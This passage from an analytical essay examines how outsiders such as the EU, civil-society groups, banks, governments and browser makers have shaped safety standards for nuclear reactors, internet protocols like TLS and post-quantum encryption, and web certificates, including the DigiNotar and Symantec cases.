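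The EU's influence is easier to establish than that of most treaties because the governments' earlier plans are also on record. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that Slovakia wanted to run Bohunice V1 until 2012 and that the EU called this unacceptable. Bulgaria wanted to keep Kozloduy units 3 and 4 running until some time between 2008 and 2010. The EU replied that the 2006 closure date was not negotiable, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Kozloduy must close*.

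Bulgaria shut units 3 and 4 on 31 December 2006 and joined the EU the next day. Lithuania and Slovakia had joined in May 2004, before closing anything. The EU could no longer withhold membership if their promises slipped again, but the closure dates were now in their accession treaties, which the EU's court could enforce, and much of the money was still to come. Bulgaria never restarted its two reactors, though its energy minister talked of doing so if the region ran seriously short of electricity. DefenceTalk noted that he would need the EU's permission.

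The money did less to get the sites cleaned up. In 2016 the auditors found that the programmes had not given the three countries the right incentives to dismantle their plants promptly and cheaply. Lithuania's finishing date had slipped by another nine years, to 2038.

### Bulgaria's case for units 3 and 4

Many Bulgarians thought the EU was closing two good reactors for political reasons. After reviewing units 3 and 4 at the government's request, the IAEA (2002) reported the plant managers' estimate that investment in safety between 1991 and 2006 would exceed €700 million. The operator, Kozloduy NPP, said in its annual report that the IAEA's experts had found safety there "comparable" to that of Western reactors of the same age. The IAEA's own annual report, as quoted by Eurochicago (2011), is slightly more guarded, comparing the units' safety with improvements at plants of similar age "elsewhere"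 without mentioning the West.

In September 2002 the government announced that it would close the two units only if an EU technical team confirmed that they were still unsafe (IWPR's *Bulgaria Backtracks on Reactor Closures*). EU experts visited in November 2003 and, according to Eurochicago, found that Bulgaria had dealt with the problems from their previous review. This is better evidence than the operator's because the reviewers came from the side demanding closure. The closure date did not change. Energia.gr's *A Reluctant Bulgaria pays for EU Entry by Closing Nuclear Reactors* (2006) quotes Vladimir Branov, who operated unit 3, as saying that "purely political criteria" had decided the matter.

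The EU's position was also weak because, as RFE/RL pointed out, its enlargement plan called for closures but contained no nuclear safety rules that a candidate could try to meet. Slovakia had already agreed to close Bohunice V1 when a joint assessment by Western Europe's own nuclear regulators, WENRA (2000), concluded that the plant should reach the safety level of Western reactors of its age if Slovakia could solve one remaining problem, how to contain the effects of a large pipe break.

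But the same regulators gave the EU good engineering reasons to worry about the other plants. They said that Ignalina could not realistically reach Western safety levels and that all four of the older Kozloduy units fell below an acceptable level. They expected the remaining work at Kozloduy to take significant time and effort even if Bulgaria solved the containment problem. So the choice of which designs to worry about was mostly sound. The refusal to reconsider units 3 and 4 after 2002 looks much more political. If Bulgaria had won a reprieve for its upgraded reactors, Slovakia would probably have asked for one too.

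A fixed closure date is also easier to check than a safety standard, because there is little room to dispute whether a reactor is running. In 1995 Bulgaria and the G7 could argue about whether a steel vessel had been tested properly, much as Washington and Moscow had argued about earthquakes. But a fixed date gives the owner no reward for making the reactor safer, so a country that spent heavily on improvements got the same treatment as one that spent little.

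### Metsamor, where the EU offered money alone

Armenia's Metsamor plant, which is in an earthquake zone, has two reactors of the older pressurised type. Armenia shut both after the 1988 earthquake but restarted the second in 1995. In 1998 it agreed with the EU to close the plant by 2004, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Armenia missed the deadline, and the EU froze its aid.

In 2004 the EU offered to give Armenia €100 million once it set a closing date for its nuclear plant (AFP, *EU Offers Armenia 100 Million Euros To Shut Down Nuclear Plant*, 2004). Armenia's trade minister replied that closing the plant safely and replacing it could cost as much as $1 billion (Bellona, 2004). The EU repeated the offer in 2008, again without success.

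The amount of money offered doesn't explain why Lithuania agreed to close its reactors and Armenia refused. Lithuania agreed to close 3,000 megawatts of capacity for about €500 million, or roughly €170,000 per megawatt, which both sides described as "a good deal" in Nuclear Engineering International's *Europe yes, nuclear no*. The EU was offering Armenia more per megawatt, about €240,000, to close Metsamor's 416 megawatts. Lithuania later received far more than €500 million, but it had already agreed by then. The likely explanation is membership, which the EU never offered Armenia.

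The lack of a membership offer is not the only possible reason Armenia kept the Metsamor plant open. Azerbaijan and Turkey had closed their borders with Armenia during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, cutting most of its supply routes. Armenia had already gone without the plant once, and the government restarted it because of what the World Nuclear Association's *Armenia* (2023) calls "severe energy shortages". Metsamor supplied about 40 per cent of the country's electricity, and Armenia had fewer ways to replace it than Lithuania or Bulgaria did. Even with an offer of membership, Armenia might have refused to close the plant before it had another source of power.

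Kozloduy offers a cleaner comparison. Bulgaria broke its promise to close reactors there when closure brought only a grant, but kept a later promise when closure also brought EU membership. The plant and the country were the same both times, so geography and reactor design cannot explain the difference. The money also grew, however, so membership cannot be the whole explanation.

OC Media reports that Armenia now plans to run Metsamor until 2036 and that its prime minister has mentioned 2046. The plant shut down in April 2026 for its latest upgrades, under a $65 million contract with a subsidiary of Russia's state nuclear company. According to New Eastern Europe (2026), some experts in Georgia, which trades electricity with Armenia, would prefer a modern replacement to immediate closure.

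### Switzerland's amendment and the Vienna Declaration

The Fukushima disaster of March 2011, in which an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors in Japan to melt down, reopened the question of what the Convention should require. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment that would require designers and builders to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The amendment's most expensive provision stated that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants".

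Two-thirds of the members voting in April 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. But they then decided the conference would work by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. Unnamed diplomats told reporters that the United States and Russia were working against the amendment, even as their relations collapsed over Ukraine. Swissinfo noted their shared interest, since the United States generated more nuclear power than any other country and Russia exported the most reactors. According to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015), opponents argued that the amendment would get stuck in national parliaments. That risk was real, as the unratified test-ban treaty shows, but the argument was also convenient for governments whose older plants might have needed costly work.

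The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and adopted a declaration instead of the Swiss amendment. The official record, the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015), includes both texts. The declaration keeps most of the Swiss objective for new plants. Its principles for existing plants are regular safety assessments and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The members adopted the principles as a political commitment with no legal force, to guide them "as appropriate", and agreed to report on their progress at later review meetings.

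ENSI, Switzerland's nuclear regulator, called the result a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. It did change the discussion, since the Swiss objective became part of every later review. The lack of a binding amendment was a real legal loss, but a smaller one than it might seem, because the treaty has no penalties. Having its own reactors made Switzerland a participant in the talks, but gave it little leverage over two larger nuclear powers, because it could not offer them anything they wanted or take away anything they had.

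Armenia attended the conference and joined the consensus. Because the declaration calls for practicable improvements, both the upgrades at Metsamor and running the plant for another ten years are compatible with it.

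## Civil-society groups, banks and governments in internet standards bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols, or technical standards, that computers use to exchange data, including those that encrypt web traffic. A weakness in that encryption can expose many people's messages and passwords at once. Anyone can take part in the IETF without paying a membership fee or representing a government. It decides by "rough consensus", so in principle a single objector cannot block a decision, whereas any one government could block agreement at the Vienna conference on the Swiss amendment. If openness is what outsiders need, they should do well at the IETF.

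### How the IETF decides

Anyone can write a draft. A working group, made up of whoever joins its mailing list, decides whether to adopt the draft, argues over the text, and then holds a "last call" to check whether it is ready. A steering group of experienced engineers, the IESG, then asks the wider IETF for comments and approves the draft for publication as a numbered Request for Comments, or RFC.

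The working group does not vote formally. Instead, its chairs judge whether it has reached rough consensus. In RFC 7282, a 2014 guide to the procedure, Pete Resnick advised chairs to focus more on whether the group has properly considered each objection than on how many people hold it. Under this approach, five people with an unanswered technical objection can outweigh a hundred supporters. At meetings, people sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chairs can gauge opinion without counting people.

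RFCs are voluntary, so they have an effect only if the makers of browsers, servers and phones implement them. These companies also employ many of the engineers who take part in the IETF. The IETF meets for a week three times a year, and outsiders have to pay the fee and travel costs, find the time to attend, and keep up with thousands of emails between meetings. A browser company pays staff to do this. It can also test a proposal on live traffic and report the results, while an outsider has to persuade someone else to run the test.

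### What the human-rights advocates obtained

In October 2014 two human-rights advocates proposed that the IETF's research arm should study how protocols affect human rights. The core members of the group they set up were a lawyer who ran a Brazilian digital-rights organisation, a technologist from a British free-expression group, and a long-standing IETF engineer. About 75 people were active in the group over the next three years, roughly a third each from industry, campaign groups and universities. As many as 120 came to its meetings, so gaining access was not the main difficulty for outsiders.

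In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, Cath uses 65 interviews and two years of fieldwork to examine why the advocates nevertheless achieved little. She finds that IETF engineers regard technology as "non-prescriptive". They think a protocol connects people who have chosen to use it, and that its designers neither can nor should dictate what those people do with it. They therefore saw a human-rights requirement as an attempt to control use. They also trusted what they could measure on a network, but much of the advocates' evidence was about people's lives. When Cath told a meeting of network operators in 2016 that they should consider the social effects of their decisions, one remarked that the "young female anthropologist pushes all the wrong buttons".

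The engineers were partly right, because a protocol's designers cannot foresee most of its uses, but some design decisions favour one group over another whatever the designers intend. When designing QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, the engineers had to decide whether to include a "spin bit", a signal that helps network operators measure delays but might also reveal something about users. They made it optional, in keeping with their preference for leaving decisions to others, but someone still had to choose whether it would be on or off by default.

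The advocates published their guidance as RFC 8280 in October 2017. It contains questions for protocol designers, such as whether a protocol would make censorship easier or work badly over a poor connection. It is a research document, and no working group has to use it. Cath reports "limited success" in getting engineers to use it. Her finding is more believable because she co-wrote RFC 8280 and had reason to hope for a better result. The research group published revised guidelines in 2024, but it is hard to identify a widely used protocol that works differently because of either document.

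### Mass surveillance as an attack

Edward Snowden had far more effect on the IETF without joining it. In June 2013 the former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) began disclosing documents showing that the agency and its British partner were collecting enormous amounts of internet traffic. At an IETF meeting in Vancouver that November, participants hummed strongly in favour of treating such surveillance as an attack. Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig wrote this position into RFC 7258, which the IETF published in May 2014. RFC 7258 states that pervasive monitoring is a technical attack that protocol designers should work against where possible.

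Farrell and Tschofenig explained that they meant "attack" in the technical sense, regardless of the listener's motive. The word was helpful because a protocol works the same way for a police force as for a criminal gang, and engineers could agree to resist both without taking a position on which surveillance was justified. Cath-Speth (2021), in *Changing Minds and Machines*, the thesis behind Cath's article, calls this kind of reasoning "engineered innocence". She argues that IETF engineers mostly intervene in public-interest matters when something threatens their own commitments, particularly to liberty and autonomy. This would explain why they welcomed a rule against surveillance and resisted a broader one about human rights.

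RFC 7258 also did more to change later designs. QUIC has encryption built in, and version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts connections to websites, hides more of the opening exchange than its predecessor. However, the IETF working group that revised the main web protocol could not agree to make encryption compulsory. The makers of Chrome and Firefox settled the matter by supporting the new version only over encrypted connections. They have similar power over the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Web companies had been moving towards encryption before 2013, so Snowden doesn't deserve all the credit. His influence also depended on his having worked on the inside, although it was the documents that persuaded people.

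### The banks and TLS 1.3

The banks had money, technical staff and a specific request, but they made it late. In September 2016, more than two years after the working group began designing TLS 1.3, a representative of a financial-industry association asked the group, on its mailing list, to keep an old method of agreeing on encryption keys. One cryptographer replied that the banks had come forward when the work was nearly over.

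With the old method, a customer's browser chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's long-term public key. Anybody with the matching private key could decrypt the connection, even from a recording made years earlier. Banks put copies of the private key on monitoring equipment in their data centres to look for fraud and malicious software. In TLS 1.3, both sides create temporary keys for each connection and then discard them, so the server's long-term key no longer lets a thief read old recordings or the banks' equipment read the traffic.

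In 2017, engineers sympathetic to the banks proposed letting a server reuse a "temporary" key many times and share it with the monitoring equipment. A later version would have required the browser's consent. The working group was divided and reached no consensus to adopt either proposal, so the IETF published TLS 1.3 without them in August 2018. That autumn ETSI, a European standards body, published a version with reusable keys. In June 2026 the IETF group's co-chair, Salowey (2026), reported in *WG Last Call* that the group had agreed to forbid reusing keys across connections, which it had previously only advised against. The reasons this time concerned privacy and newer kinds of key.

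Banks could still keep the older TLS on their internal networks, or decrypt traffic at their own machine before passing it on, but they lost a convenient method with the IETF's approval. Asking earlier might have helped, but their request would still have weakened a protection that most of the group wanted. The human-rights advocates had spent three years in the IETF and hadn't obtained much either. In this case the engineers' resistance to outside demands probably made ordinary users safer.

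### A vote on copy protection

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages, and its dues-paying members can vote. In 2012, Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed a standard there that would let browsers play copy-protected video. The browser passes the encrypted video to separate software, whose maker keeps its workings secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, joined the W3C in 2013 to oppose the standard.

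EFF's main worry was a US law that can make it illegal to bypass copy protection even for a lawful purpose. A researcher who found a security flaw in the secret software might risk a lawsuit for examining it. When EFF could not stop the work, it offered to accept the standard if members promised not to use that law against researchers and others who had broken no other law. The members could not agree on this. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and had the final say as W3C's director, approved the standard in July 2017. He argued that without it people would watch the same films in separate apps, with less protection for their privacy.

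EFF then forced W3C's first appeal vote. It lost by 108 to 57, with 20 abstentions, and resigned on 18 September 2017, the day W3C published the standard. EFF had persuaded more members than its usual allies, but the main browsers had included the feature for years by then, so winning the vote would not have removed it. As a member, EFF could vote on the text, but it did not make a browser and could not withhold anything else that Google or Netflix needed.

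### Dual EC and the suspicion of a participant

Participation can also damage a safety standard. Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. Staff from the National Security Agency (NSA) had been closely involved in writing it, and one of the methods, Dual EC, came from the NSA.

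Dual EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. The generator multiplies *Q* by a secret number *s* and releases most of the result as output. It then multiplies *P* by *s* to get its next secret. If whoever chose the points knew a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*, they could reconstruct *sQ* from the output with a little guessing and multiply it by *e*. The result, *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, would give them the generator's next secret and all its later output.

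Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *e*, and nobody outside the agency has proved that it did. NIST kept Dual EC in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had deliberately worked to weaken Dual EC. NIST then advised against using it and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a contract that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly accepting a weakened method.

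Dual EC was never an IETF standard, but the NSA takes part in the IETF too. A standards body can need a participant with this much expertise and still struggle to check its work. The researchers' published warning was correct, but the method was removed only after documents were leaked.

### The dispute over post-quantum encryption

This history helps to explain why a dispute over an optional setting in TLS became so bitter. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the methods that browsers and servers have long used to agree on keys, and eavesdroppers can record traffic now in the hope of decrypting it later. In August 2024, after a public international competition, NIST standardised a replacement, ML-KEM. Most companies adopted it in a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. The dispute was over whether the IETF should also publish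 instructions for using ML-KEM alone.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody breaks ML-KEM by 2040 and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that a quantum computer breaks the older method. The hybrid fails only if both are broken, so its chance of failure is 1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for ML-KEM alone. Once a suitable quantum computer exists, the older method adds no protection and both figures are 2 per cent, so the hybrid is most useful during the transition. People on both sides could accept this calculation and still disagree about the probabilities.

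In the first call for opinions, in April 2025, 23 people favoured adopting the draft, six opposed it and one was ambivalent, according to a review for the IETF by Paul Wouters, a member of its steering group (IETF, 2025). Supporters wanted it mainly for organisations that have to follow NIST's standards. Opponents answered that the second layer adds almost no overhead and that people outside the IETF would take an RFC as approval. Wouters upheld the chairs' finding of consensus. He noted that software with the option already existed, and thought the case against publication rested on opinions about risk that others did not share.

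*Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025) challenged both the procedure and the conclusion. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer, designed the curve used in the older half of the most widely used hybrid, so he knows the subject unusually well and has some personal connection to it. His appeals failed. But after a last call that autumn, Salowey (2025) told the mailing list that there was no consensus to publish the draft as it stood. Most people wanted to publish it, a significant number wanted changes, and a few wanted no document at all.

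Repeating the last call did not settle the matter either. The chairs said in March 2026 that they were working through the issues, and Bernstein complained on his website, cr.yp.to (2026), that they should have published a count. Before the third call closed in July, the campaigner Andrew Lee appealed for support on another mailing list, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026). He claimed that the second call had gone 22 to 21 against publication, a figure the chairs never confirmed. Someone replied on that list that the process was not a vote and that the chairs could ignore dozens of people who joined in July just to object.

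The record of the third call includes messages from an NSA address, a Vodafone employee and an American defence laboratory, as well as from Bernstein and other critics. Three bodies that write standards for mobile networks and Wi-Fi had also told the IETF that they wanted a stable document to refer to. These bodies were outsiders to the working group, but they could help get its document used, because equipment makers would follow their standards.

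On 19 July the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026), a security consultant, reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with proven expertise. A European Commission official asked for the numbers and the weighing method, but Salowey declined to give any further analysis. Ivezic thinks the decision was defensible but the refusal was a mistake. That seems fair. If chairs counted every newcomer, the side with the larger following would win, but once they decide whose opinions count, others need a way to check their judgment.

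The critics did get changes. When the steering group (IESG) approved the hybrid standard, it recorded in its notice that the working group could not agree on which hybrids to mark as recommended. By June 2026 the working group had agreed to recommend the most common one, and its chairs presented this as an answer to the critics' concerns. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), which was awaiting publication in November, marks the standalone version as one the IETF has not evaluated. It also includes a warning about random numbers that cites research on Dual EC. The security researcher Jacob Appelbaum had pointed out that ML-KEM reveals some raw random output to the other side of the connection, which could help somebody exploit a faulty random number generator.

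Companies' actions depended less on the outcome. Cloudflare (2026), which handles traffic for many websites, said in April that post-quantum encryption already protected more than two-thirds of the human traffic it received over TLS, though the IETF did not publish the hybrid standard until August. Late in the year the NSA itself was pointing organisations to the hybrids, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, although its rules for national-security systems specify ML-KEM. This makes it harder to believe the simplest version of the critics' suspicions, that the agency wanted everyone to drop the second layer, but it does not disprove those suspicions.

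New research meanwhile gave reasons to keep both layers. iTnews reported that Anthropic had disclosed mathematical results that raise theoretical questions about the family of methods that includes ML-KEM, though an independent panel judged that the results fall far short of breaking ML-KEM. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reported a substantial advance against at least one of the older systems, though Mozilla did not know the details. Firefox still prefers the hybrid, which now protects 52 per cent of the browser's TLS connections. Mozilla says that much of the remainder is due to servers that do not yet support the hybrid.

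### Signals for AI crawlers

Outsiders came closest to writing a standard themselves in the IETF's work on AI preferences. Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages. The file does not let them say, for example, that a search engine may index an article but an AI company may not train a model on it. A working group formed in 2025 is trying to define a vocabulary for such preferences and a way to attach them to web content.

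The civil-society organisation Open Future reports in *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that the vocabulary draft was based on its own proposal and that its staff member Paul Keller was co-editing it. The July 2025 meeting largely accepted the overall approach. An outsider with a usable draft therefore influenced the text more than the human-rights group had with general guidance. Keller's co-editor, Martin Thomson, is an engineer with long IETF experience, which probably helped.

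Agreement on the details has been much harder to reach. Publishers, including the BBC, took part in a last call that September. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), which the group labels as AI-generated and not authoritative, records that the call failed to reach consensus. The official minutes from March (IETF, 2026) are consistent with that. The chair, Mark Nottingham, said that the group had removed many contentious terms and made progress at its special meetings, but little in between. In April some participants were asking how a private licence between a publisher and an AI company should override a general preference. The August draft of *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus, although the group had planned to submit a finished version that month.

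Even a finished vocabulary would only let publishers state a preference, which a crawler's operator could ignore. European law may make that preference harder to ignore. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders use a machine-readable notice to opt their works out of certain kinds of data mining, and AI companies that signed the EU's 2025 code of practice promised to follow robots.txt. Publishers therefore have reason to argue over individual words in the draft, which a court might one day have to interpret.

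## Web certificates: rules set by the makers of browsers

Hardly anyone will buy a website certificate that browsers reject, so the companies that issue certificates cannot ignore browser makers the way operators of AI crawlers can ignore publishers.

A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real website. When a customer opens her bank's site, the bank's server sends a certificate tying the site's name to the key that protects the connection. Without this check, an encrypted connection could still lead to an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities, or issuers, confirm that an applicant controls a web address and then sign the certificate. A browser accepts the signature only if it traces back to an issuer on a trusted list, which comes with the browser or the operating system. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main lists.

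Almost any issuer on a browser maker's list can vouch for any site in the world, so one careless issuer endangers everybody. If a browser maker removes an issuer, people visiting the sites of that issuer's customers see a warning instead of the page, and the customers soon buy their certificates elsewhere. The browser makers are participants, since their own products depend on certificates. Their leverage is a form of conditionality in which the reward is a place on the list. They can remove an issuer at any time, whereas the EU could not revoke Bulgaria's membership once it had joined.

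### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch issuer that also supplied certificates for government services. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and created the first false certificate on 10 July. The security company Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates in its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that managed certificates and had tampered with their logs.

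DigiNotar found false certificates on 19 July, after its staff repaired an automatic check that had stopped working. It cancelled them and hired a security firm, but did not warn the browser makers. It had missed a certificate that covered Google's sites. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, probably exposing people's email and passwords.

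A Gmail user raised the alarm on 28 August, writing on a Google support forum that Chrome would not open the site. Chrome, unlike Firefox at the time, ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. The user was an outsider, but he noticed the attack only because a browser maker had built that check.

Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list within days. Johnathan Nightingale, Mozilla's director of Firefox engineering, gave three reasons in *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011): DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and people were already using them. Another issuer, Comodo, had suffered a break-in that March but reported it immediately, and it stayed on the list. Some readers who commented on Nightingale's post suspected that Comodo was too big to remove. One replied that punishing an issuer for admitting a mistake would teach the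 others to hide theirs. The facts are consistent with both explanations, since Comodo was large and had reported its break-in honestly.

The Dutch government at first persuaded Mozilla to exempt the certificates DigiNotar had issued under a government programme, arguing that the intruder had not reached them. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had breached the server used for those certificates. The government withdrew its assurance and Mozilla ended the exemption. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the Gmail user's post. The Dutch tax administration used some DigiNotar certificates in its own systems for longer, because those did not depend on a browser's list.

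### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec was a much bigger issuer, selling certificates under names such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. According to HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017), Google discovered in 2015 that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Symantec stayed on the lists. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, showed on a public forum that Symantec had issued more certificates that the sites' owners had not ordered. He found them in public certificate logs, which Google had been pressing issuers to use so that anyone could look for mistakes.

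Google investigated Symantec and concluded that it had let several other organisations issue certificates "without the appropriate or necessary oversight" (quoted in gHacks' *Google*). HTML Goodies reported more than 30,000 improperly issued certificates, while Symantec admitted to 127. The two sides were probably counting different things. If nobody supervised a partner's checks, every certificate from that partner is suspect, though most may have gone to the right owner.

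Google proposed penalties in March 2017 and settled on a plan in July, after a long public debate. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the plan. Chrome 65 rejected certificates issued from Symantec's old system after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, in the spring of 2018, rejected those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest. Chrome 70 rejected the rest that autumn. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to another issuer, DigiCert.

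The process took about a year and a half, compared with just over three weeks for DigiNotar. DigiNotar's case was more urgent because attackers were already using its certificates, and Symantec was also a larger issuer. If Chrome had rejected all of Symantec's certificates overnight, its users would have seen warnings on a large number of legitimate sites, and many would have blamed Chrome. Removing a large issuer therefore also hurts the browser maker, unless it first gives the issuer's customers time to switch.

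Ayer had good evidence but could not penalise Symantec, while Google could act on what he found. The scientists who monitored Soviet test sites also produced evidence that others could check, but no company or government could have excluded a nuclear power from anything it needed as easily as Google excluded Symantec.

### From 825 days to 47

The issuers and browser makers write many of their shared rules in the CA/Browser Forum, which, unlike the IETF, counts votes. A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers who vote for or against it and a majority of the browser makers. One of their longest disputes has been over how long a certificate may last.

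Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage when something goes wrong. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) points out that someone who sells a web address may still hold a valid certificate for it and could impersonate the new owner. Long lifetimes also delay repairs. Browsers needed five years to phase out one broken method of signing certificates because some certificates lasted that long.

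Issuers could also reuse old checks. Under the 2019 rules, an issuer could confirm who controlled an address, wait 825 days, and then use that confirmation to issue a certificate valid for another 825. The information could therefore be 1,650 days old, about four and a half years, before anyone had to check again. Limiting each step to 398 days reduces the maximum to 796 days. From 2029 the maximum will be 57 days, with 10 for reusing the check and 47 for the certificate.

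The votes in this table come from CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), *Ballot SC031* (2020) and *Ballot SC081v3* (2025).

| Vote | Maximum lifetime | Issuers | Browser makers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstaining | 7 for, 0 against | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, together with other browser requirements | 15 for, 4 against, 1 abstaining | 5 for, 0 against, 1 abstaining | Passed |
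| April 2025 | 47 days by 2029, in stages | 25 for, 0 against, 5 abstaining | 4 for, 0 against | Passed |

The browser makers had not always agreed. In an earlier failed vote, Google and Mozilla supported shorter lifetimes, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 opposed them, and Apple abstained, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22*. By 2019 all the browser makers were in favour, but most issuers were still against. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) explained why the issuer Entrust voted no. He complained that nobody had provided a full analysis of the benefits, and reported that 81 per cent of the DigiCert customers who answered a survey opposed the change. Seventy per cent could not replace certificates automatically, so a shorter lifetime meant more manual work.

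In February 2020 Apple told the forum that it would impose the limit anyway. From 1 September its devices would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. In *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, Helme wrote that Safari, Apple's browser, had a share of about 18 per cent and judged that this was enough to impose the limit. Suppose an online shop earns $1,000 a day, 18 per cent of it from Safari users. A certificate that Safari rejects would cost the shop up to $180 a day, far more than the cost of renewing every year. Issuers therefore have little reason to sell such a certificate, even if every other browser would accept it.

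The strictest large browser effectively sets the limit for all of them. Apple reduced the risk to itself by exempting existing certificates.

Apple gave formal notice of its limit on certificates on a Mozilla discussion list in March (Wilson (2020), in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*). Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla (Apple's representative was also named Wilson) replied that she would have preferred a decision by the forum but that "the ball is already rolling". Google announced the same limit for Chrome in June. Mozilla followed in July, after every issuer on its list had said it intended to comply by September.

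The forum finished voting a week later. Seven of the issuers that had voted no in 2019 now voted yes, and the four that voted no had all done so in 2019 too. Apple's announcement is the obvious explanation, since the limit was the same and only ten months had passed. The votes alone don't prove this, because the 2020 proposal combined the limit with other rules that issuers may have liked. HARICA, a Greek issuer, voted yes while still calling the 398-day limit controversial. Mozilla's survey is better evidence because it shows that the issuers had decided to change their practices before the forum changed the rule.

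In 2025 no issuer voted against a proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes much further. Apple proposed the change, with support from Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo. The maximum fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, by AppViewX, which sells tools for managing certificates, argues that the browser makers' unity made the result "effectively inevitable". Some issuers may also have been persuaded. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, had long given away 90-day certificates that websites could renew automatically, which showed that short lifetimes were practical. The vote doesn't show whether issuers had changed their minds or given up resisting.

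The earlier limit has lasted, partly because the browser makers enforce it. After the 2020 deadline, GoDaddy issued some certificates that were valid for longer than the limit allowed. Ryan Sleevi, who had written the 2019 and 2020 proposals for Google, filed a public complaint, *GoDaddy*. Google warned that an issuer that broke the limit could lose its place on Chrome's list.

### Kazakhstan and the European Union

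Governments have no vote in the forum, but two tried from outside it to change which certificates browsers trust. In July 2019 internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a state certificate on their devices. Once installed, it let the authorities pose as any website, read the traffic and pass it on. Researchers found that connections to dozens of addresses, including Facebook's and Google's, were being intercepted.

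Kazakhstan stopped the interception in early August, calling the system a test. Apple, Google and Mozilla did not make their browsers reject the certificate until 21 August, so the block cannot have ended the first round of interception. But it prevented the authorities from using that certificate again, and when they tried a new one in December 2020, the browser makers blocked it within weeks. The companies went further here than with DigiNotar. The Kazakh certificate was never on their lists, and browsers normally accept certificates that users add themselves, as many employers require. The companies overrode the users' choice because they believed the government had forced users to make it.

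The European Union had more leverage, because it could legally require browsers to recognise certificates and no large browser maker would give up the European market. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates from issuers approved by member states, and to display the site owner's verified identity. Most browsers had recently stopped displaying owners' names prominently, after research suggested that few users noticed them.

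In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft, which would have barred browser makers from imposing their own requirements on these certificates. The researchers feared that a government could approve an issuer and use it to intercept traffic, and that browser makers would be unable to remove that issuer.

The law the EU adopted in 2024 still contains that bar. The clearest concession is in a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles. It says that the duty does not affect browser makers' freedom to protect connections and check web addresses as they think best. The Commission also stated that it read the law this way. The letter probably helped, since it came days before the final deal, but the browser makers had been asking for this freedom for two years, so the researchers cannot take all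 the credit. A recital can guide how a court reads an article but cannot override the article, so this safeguard is weaker than the researchers wanted.

The concession is more useful because of technical standards from ETSI, the European body that published the banks' version of TLS. They allow a site to use an ordinary certificate to protect the connection and a separate qualified certificate to identify its owner. The browser can then display the owner's name and still use its own trusted list to decide whether the connection is safe. If the duty keeps working this way, the EU will have changed what browsers show their users, but browser makers will still decide whom to trust.

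### Whom the browser makers answer to

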